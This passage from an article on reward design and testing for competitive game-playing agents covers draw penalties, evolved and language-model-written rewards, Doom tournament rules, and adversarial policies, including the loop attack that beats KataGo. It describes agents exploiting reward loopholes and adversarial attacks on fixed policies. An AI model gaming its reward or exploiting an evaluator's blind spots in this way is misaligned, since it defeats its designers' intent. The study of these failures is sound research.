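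The size of the bonuses helps to explain the sumo result. A two-legged wrestler earned 5 points for every step it stayed upright and 1,000 for winning. At the discount factor of 0.995, standing forever is worth 5/0.005 = 1,000 points, as much as an immediate win. Suppose a bout ends in a draw after 500 steps, a draw or loss is penalized 1,000 points, and an attack would settle the bout at step 100. Apart from the smaller bonuses and penalties, attacking is worthwhile only with at least an 87% chance of winning. Without the standing bonus, the threshold falls to 43%.

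Fading out the bonuses has no guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. The final reward depends only on the result, but the agent may never unlearn habits from the earlier stage. In these games, the early bonuses seem to have taught general skills without locking the agent into a poor strategy.

### How much a draw should cost

Bansal and colleagues gave both sumo wrestlers −1,000 points for a draw, the same as for a loss. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw −d. An agent that can attack with a chance p of winning, or wait for a certain draw, should attack when

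p > (1 − d)/2

If a draw scores zero, the agent needs a better than even chance of winning to justify risking a loss, but if a draw is penalized as heavily as a loss, any chance of winning is enough. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trains fighters whose bodies change as they learn, sets the draw penalty between these two levels. In its version of sumo, a win scores 2,000 points, a loss −2,000 and a draw −1,000, so the threshold is a 25% chance of winning. According to the paper, agents might not learn to be aggressive without the penalty.

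Discounting can undo much of this effect because waiting postpones the penalty, which is why the threshold in the sumo example was 43% rather than zero. A designer who wants the penalty to discourage stalling should check the threshold using the agent's actual discount factor and match length.

A draw penalty also changes the goal. An agent penalized as much for a draw as for a defeat has no reason to play for a draw from a losing position. That is fine if the designers consider a draw worthless, but a mistake if the competition counts a draw as half a win.

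### Rewards that evolve to win games

Designers can tune the weights using match results instead of setting them by hand. Jaderberg did this in a Capture the Flag shooter, where teams score by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it to their own. The game's usual points system awards a player 6 points for capturing the flag, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying it, and 1 for picking it up. Tagging a player temporarily removes them from the game.

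Each agent had its own weights for 13 events, including some that the usual system ignores, such as being tagged. The training had two levels:

- Within its games, an agent learned to increase the discounted sum of its own weighted rewards.
- Across the population, a selection process changed the weights to increase the agents' chance of winning.

Thirty agents trained together. The system regularly compared pairs of them, and an agent that was clearly weaker copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. After a change, the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

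Under this process, weights survive only if the agents trained with them win. If the weight on tagging were too high, for example, agents might chase opponents, neglect the flag, and lose to agents with better weights. The same method could have tested whether the King of the Hill agent's combat rewards were too high.

Unlike the full system, the best agents trained on the game's usual points stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players, and agents rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. But the full system also had a network that worked at two speeds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolved rewards. Jaderberg also tested two versions that allow a fairer comparison. Both trained as populations without that network, one with the usual points and one with evolved rewards. Jaderberg credits the final strength to the combination of components.

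The method requires a lot of training, since each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of play. The selection process also measures winning only against other agents in the population. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers learned to beat the agents consistently by studying their usual routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

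### Rewards written by language models

Eureka uses a language model to write reward functions as code, trains agents on many of them in parallel, and keeps the best. It needs a separate numerical measure of success to compare them. In a game where only winning matters, that measure could be the win rate against a varied set of opponents.

Ma and colleagues had no single measure of success for Gran Turismo, because they wanted agents that were good sports as well as fast. They gave GPT-4o the names and descriptions of the variables it could use in a reward function, but not the game's code. Training one agent to the level of Gran Turismo Sophy takes about ten days on a high-end processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so they trained an agent on each candidate reward for only about a fifth as long.

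A second model, GPT-4.1, watched videos of the trained agents, looked at their driving data and chose the better agent in each pair. After the first round, the system also used these choices to reject poor reward functions before training. For each earlier pair of clips, it checked whether a new reward function would give the higher average reward to the clip that GPT-4.1 had preferred. The alignment score was

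σ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

A score of 1 means the reward function agrees with every choice, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If it agrees on 80 of 100 pairs, it scores 0.6. The system trained agents only on the highest-scoring candidates.

This check looks for the reversals that make a proxy hackable, but only in clips from agents that already exist. A new reward function can therefore pass the check and still produce an agent that exploits a loophole no earlier agent used. The human feedback that made the system much more reliable came from one of the researchers, and the experiments used one car on one track, so the method may not work as well elsewhere.

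Nair and Karim cite two other promising results. One system's rewards for Minecraft agents raised task completion by 15 percentage points over hand-written ones. Another system corrected its own reward functions and raised success in a car-racing task from 9% to 74%. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a branching tree of possible revisions and reports strong results on physical control tasks, though not on competitive games. It still has to train many agents and call a language model many times, which the paper names as its main limitation.

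Nair and Karim instead trained a squad in four tactics, then had a small language model, Mistral 7B, choose among them during play. Against an opponent that changed its own tactics, the squad won 24% of its games, compared with 11% for a squad trained without tactics. Against an aggressive opponent, the model's choices made the squad worse. Mistral chose to surround the opponent 83.8% of the time, regardless of the opponent. The squads also had different training rewards, so the improvement may have come from those rather than from the model's choices. A squad always ordered to surround the opponent would be a useful comparison.

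### Rewarding only wins

The obvious objection to all these methods is that designers should reward only winning if that is the goal. Doing so removes the risk that an agent will prefer a bonus to a win, but it brings back the lack of feedback that led Lample and Chaplot to shape Arnold's reward.

In a small Dota 2 experiment, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for the result. The agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, reaching a skill rating of 155 against the program's 100, but it needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward. The agent played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights near the end, perhaps because those fights happened closer to the result. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, so this experiment doesn't show whether rewarding only wins could produce an agent that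 strong.

The failure in Capture the Flag is weaker evidence than it seems, because the discount factor was 0.99 and agents made 15 decisions a second. A win 30 seconds away kept only about 1% of its value, and a win at the end of a match was worth almost nothing at the start. Berner and colleagues raised their discount factor to 0.99996 for the experiment that rewarded only wins, so at 7.5 decisions a second, a win 45 minutes away kept about 44% of its value.

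Draws may also matter. Untrained Capture the Flag players probably almost never bring a flag home, so most of their matches would end in a draw and earn no reward. A Dota game, by contrast, ends only when one side's ancient falls, so every finished game between two copies of an agent gives one of them a win. Rewarding only wins is most likely to work when untrained agents' games usually have a winner and the discount factor lets the result influence early decisions.

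Bansal and colleagues' approach is a good compromise when untrained agents almost never win. Their agents learned basic skills from bonuses, then spent most of their training rewarded only for results. But a reward for winning covers only what the rules count as a win. It wouldn't have taught Sophy sportsmanship, and it can't discourage camping if camping beats the agent's opponents.

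## Match rules and the choice of opponents

A designer can change which style of play scores best by changing the match rules or the opponents, even if the reward stays the same. Both changed in the Doom tournament between 2016 and 2017.

### A death penalty created by a rule

In 2016, bots respawned as soon as they died, and being killed by an opponent did not reduce their frag count. For 2017, Wydmuch and colleagues made every dead bot wait ten seconds before respawning, to encourage survival instead of "reckless killing" and to limit how many frags strong bots could score against weak ones. They also disabled crouching because it gave bots an enormous advantage for one hard-coded key press, although learning to crouch effectively without hard-coding would arguably have been an achievement.

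Marvin won Track 1 that year with 248 frags in 100 minutes, an average of 0.41 frags every ten seconds. Each death took away ten seconds of play, so Marvin lost about 0.4 frags per death, although the scoring formula had not changed. Marvin scored faster than this average while it was alive, but extra time alive would also have led to more deaths and more waiting.

With a penalty of 0.41 kills per death, a bot maximising frags should avoid any fight it has less than a 29% chance of winning. The penalty is smaller for weaker bots because they would score fewer frags in the time a death takes up. Last-placed AlphaDoom made 109 frags, so each death lost it only 0.18 frags and its threshold was 15%. Marvin probably lost more than 0.4 frags per death, since it also had to replace the armour it had collected. The rule is still mild compared with ranking bots by K/D, which would have penalised Marvin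 by at least 1.48 kills per death.

At least on paper, the wait also did what the organisers wanted about weak bots, because it removed a larger share of the easy kills than of the hard ones. AbyssII, which came seventh in Track 1 in 2016, died 542 times in 110 minutes, or about once every 12 seconds. If it had survived just as long each time but waited ten seconds after each death, it would have died about 300 times, or 45% less often. Arnold, which died about once every 30 seconds, would have died 25% less often.

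Having to wait to respawn after a death penalizes a learning agent only if the wait also takes up time in its training. Many training programs skip straight from a death to the next life, so agents trained that way have no reason to avoid dying, whatever the tournament's rules.

### Comparing 2016 with 2017

The two tournaments can't show how much the wait changed the way bots played. The bots were different, and an elimination round had removed the weakest entrants. Track 2 also moved to smaller maps, where bots met more often.

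F1 played in both years, and its frags per death fell from 1.35 to 0.57. But it entered the second tournament as a baseline from the first, so its results aren't evidence of whether developers made their bots more careful. Its kills per minute fell from 5.4 to 1.8, or to 3.5 excluding time spent waiting. Its deaths per minute alive rose from 3.8 to 5.6, probably because its opponents had improved. The organisers had also released the 2016 winners for training, and Axon, which finished two places above F1, had trained against it.

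The respawn delay changed the matches even for bots that didn't adapt to it. The nine bots in Track 1 died 2,516 times in total, so they spent about 47% of their time waiting to respawn. On average, fewer than five were on the map at once, compared with eight in 2016. Each bot therefore had fewer targets, which lowers frag counts even if no bot plays more cautiously.

A cleaner test would run the same bots on the same maps with and without the wait, then retrain them under each rule. The first comparison would measure the wait's direct effect on scores, and the second would show whether bots trained with the wait learn to avoid dying.

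### Rules against stalling

The respawn wait encourages caution, so it is the wrong choice for a designer whose agents already hide. Other rules make hiding less useful, but under each of them at least one player still has a reason to wait.

| Rule | What it discourages | Who may still gain by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit, decided on points | Both sides hiding for the whole match | The side that is ahead |
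| Shrinking play area | Hiding at the edge until the end | A player who reaches the centre first |
| Draw scored as a loss | Settling for a stalemate | A player whose opponent is likely to make a mistake |

A points decision encourages the losing player to fight, but it also gives the winning player a reason to run away. In the last seconds of a match, a player who is one kill ahead has nothing to gain from another fight, while a player who is one kill behind should accept any fight.

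What earns points also matters. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two-minute team games for language-model agents in Minecraft, a building and survival game. In one, each team harvests mushrooms in its own area, and the team with more points wins. Neither team can win by hiding, but a team can destroy the other's mushrooms or place slime blocks that stop them growing back. Denying the opponents a point improves a team's lead as much as earning one, so the scoring rewards sabotage as well as harvesting.

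A shrinking area, such as ROAR's toxic zone, doesn't make players fight before it closes in, and it may help a camper in the middle of the map by driving the other players towards the camper.

Scoring draws as losses removes the reward for a stalemate, but an agent can still find a way to win without playing normally. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new agents to beat Bansal and colleagues' agents at simulated sports, including sumo wrestling, and penalized ties like losses. In two of the games, the new agents won without ever standing up.

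In Sumo, a wrestler that fell over lost, so the new agent learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of the time against one opponent, which fell over while trying to tackle it. The rule was meant to reward wrestlers for staying up while knocking each other down, but the agent satisfied it by making itself hard to topple and waiting for its opponent to fall.

Gleave and colleagues also changed the rule to allow wins without contact. In the original version, a bout was a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it, while in their version the wrestler still standing won. They didn't train the agent under both versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the agent's behavior the new rule caused.

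### How one weakness can raise a score

The kneeling agent's success depended on how one opponent behaved. It won 88% of its bouts against that opponent but only 62% and 45% against two others, where ordinary wrestlers did better.

An average win rate over a fixed set of opponents can hide the fact that an agent has improved against only a few of them. Suppose an agent wins half its games against each of ten opponents, then finds a trick that always beats three of them. Its average win rate rises from 50% to 65%, though it plays no better against the other seven.

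K/D can rise much further than the average win rate. Suppose the agent used to get ten kills and ten deaths against each opponent, and the trick gives it 30 kills and two deaths against each of the three. Its K/D goes from 1 to 2.1. Each opponent can add at most a 100% win rate to the average, but an agent can keep killing the same weak opponent for as long as the match lasts. This is one argument for a respawn wait, and for averaging results by opponent instead of pooling all the kills.

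### Winning by falling over

The clearest example in Gleave and colleagues' experiments is the game You Shall Not Pass. A runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner fails. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The new agent fell to the ground in a contorted position, never stood up, and won 86% of the time. The runner usually fell over without being touched.

The attack took little compute. The attacker trained for 20 million steps, about eight hours on four processor cores, while the runner's side had trained for at least 680 million. The runner's policy stayed fixed throughout, so the attacker only had to find something that this one policy handled badly.

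To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues replaced its observations of its opponent's position with a constant value, so it could no longer see its opponent. As expected, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it won 99% of the time against the attacker. The attacker had been winning by affecting the runner's network with its body position, not by physically blocking the runner.

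A blocker that moved at random and another that did nothing each won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't explain the result. A designer who had tested the runner only against these two opponents would not have found the problem.

The researchers then tried to repair the runner by training it further against the attacker. This cut that attacker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both kept more of that skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose to 57%. New attackers then beat both repaired runners at least as often as before. These attackers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the repair had at least forced them to make contact.

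The runner had trained in self-play against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Those versions differed in skill, but none had an incentive to lie on the ground.

### The attacks on KataGo

Those victims played below human level, so better players might not have had such weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, is a much harder test. It learns mainly by playing itself and searches possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

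*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program won every game when KataGo didn't search and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and it could still win when KataGo used ten million. Amateur players beat the program easily, yet one of the researchers learned its method and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman Go programs.

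The attacker leads KataGo into building a loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, while surrounding the loop from outside. KataGo's network rates the loop as safe, and the attacker captures it. Such loops are rare in ordinary games, so self-play had given the network very few examples.

The researchers also tried a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing its turn too early. The rule introduced a vulnerability of its own.

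Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each one. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started a small share of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. For the second, the researchers trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds, in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

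| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
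| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks were variations on the original loop. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the loop attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. More search and training made the attacks harder, and the 4% in the table is an improvement on 97.3%. But the attackers weren't equally trained, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

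The nine-round experiment shows that results against a fixed set of opponents can be misleading. With enough search, the program usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, but the separate attacker then won 81% of its games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computing power used for the program. A win rate against known attacks is a proxy for safety against attacks in general, and training had improved the win rate much more than the safety.

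In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that alternates the two designs. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, it lowered the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the attacker in a recorded game can't adapt to the new network, so this test is easier, and earlier defences also passed tests of this kind.

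In March 2026, KataGo's creator, David Wu, described the problem as "still unsolved" in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Adding examples by hand had corrected the vast majority of positions that KataGo used to misjudge. But loops vary in size, in the groups inside and around them, and in many other ways, so the examples can always miss some combination, whereas people usually grasp the idea after seeing a few.

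KataGo also released a transformer network in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but doesn't mention loops. The earlier transformer's results suggest that the new design may not fix the weakness to loops, and testing this would require training a new attacker against it.

### Choosing better opponents

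An agent trained against a varied pool of opponents has less to gain from a trick that works on only one style of play. The opponents have to differ in style, since results from You Shall Not Pass showed that older versions of the same opponent aren't enough. Gleave and colleagues suggest continually adding new agents to the pool and letting each one train against a fixed opponent for long enough to find that opponent's weaknesses.

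Pools of opponents are also useful for rating agents. The KataGo project rates its networks against a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The project warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks. A rating from such a pool can't reveal a weakness that every member shares.

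Averaging results over a pool of opponents can hide weaknesses that the individual results reveal. An agent that wins 95% of its games against each of 19 opponents and none against the twentieth averages about 90%. Researchers should report the worst result alongside the average, and play enough games against each opponent to tell a real weakness from bad luck.

Testing agents against held-out opponents, which they never met in training, shows whether a high score depends on familiar rivals. Human players are often the hardest held-out opponents. The Counter-Strike agent and the King of the Hill agent with the best K/D both did much worse against people than against programs. But a held-out set is still fixed, and it stops being an independent test once developers use scores on it to choose between agents.

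Results are also harder to interpret when agents learn between matches. PillagerBench pits a language-model team against scripted opponents with fixed strategies and lets the team keep what it has learned from one game to the next. Schipper and colleagues built a team for it with a component that infers the opponents' tactics. Improvement over several games may mean that the team has become better at the game in general, or only at beating one script. Testing the team against an unfamiliar opponent after the last game would help distinguish the two.

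An attacker, meaning an agent trained to find another agent's weaknesses, can find failures that nobody thought to include in a pool of opponents. Its win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, so a failed attack doesn't show that the agent is safe. In the nine-round experiment, several attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat. The final attacker beat those same versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers' training had got stuck.

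The main obstacle is the computing needed to find attacks, which in that experiment was 18 times the amount needed to defend against them. More efficient searches would allow many more rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two approaches. Without training an attacker, MADRID searches for situations in which an agent plays badly. MAESTRO chooses the opponent and the surroundings together, since an agent may handle each separately but fail on the combination.

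Training against an attacker can also fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested attackers that belonged to neither side in the strategy game StarCraft II. When the researchers retrained the victims against three of these attackers on one map, the training never converged, and the victims played worse even when no attacker was present.

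In games where the players' interests partly overlap, an attacker can lower an agent's score by ruining the game for everyone. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a coin-collecting game in which an ordinary attacker refused to collect any coins, so every victim scored zero and the test revealed nothing about them. The paper's method requires the attacker to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. In a cooperative cooking game, this method found a more useful flaw in one agent, which assumed its partner would always walk around it clockwise. The same precaution makes sense in team shooters, where a sabotaging teammate could make any agent look bad.

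**Passive and idle opponents.** Matches against an opponent that never attacks show whether an agent can win without the opponent giving it chances. PillagerBench includes one team that does nothing and another that collects points without interfering. In a shooter, an agent that waits in one spot for opponents to come to it will get no kills against an opponent that stands still on the far side of the map. For much the same reason, the Pommerman researchers trained their competition agent against opponents that couldn't blow themselves up.

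Idle agents are useful as baselines too. In the penalty-kick game, the side that did nothing or moved at random won 30% to 50% of the time against some opponents. As an opponent, though, an idle agent never shoots back, so another agent could beat it every time by walking straight at it, a tactic that would work badly against other opponents.
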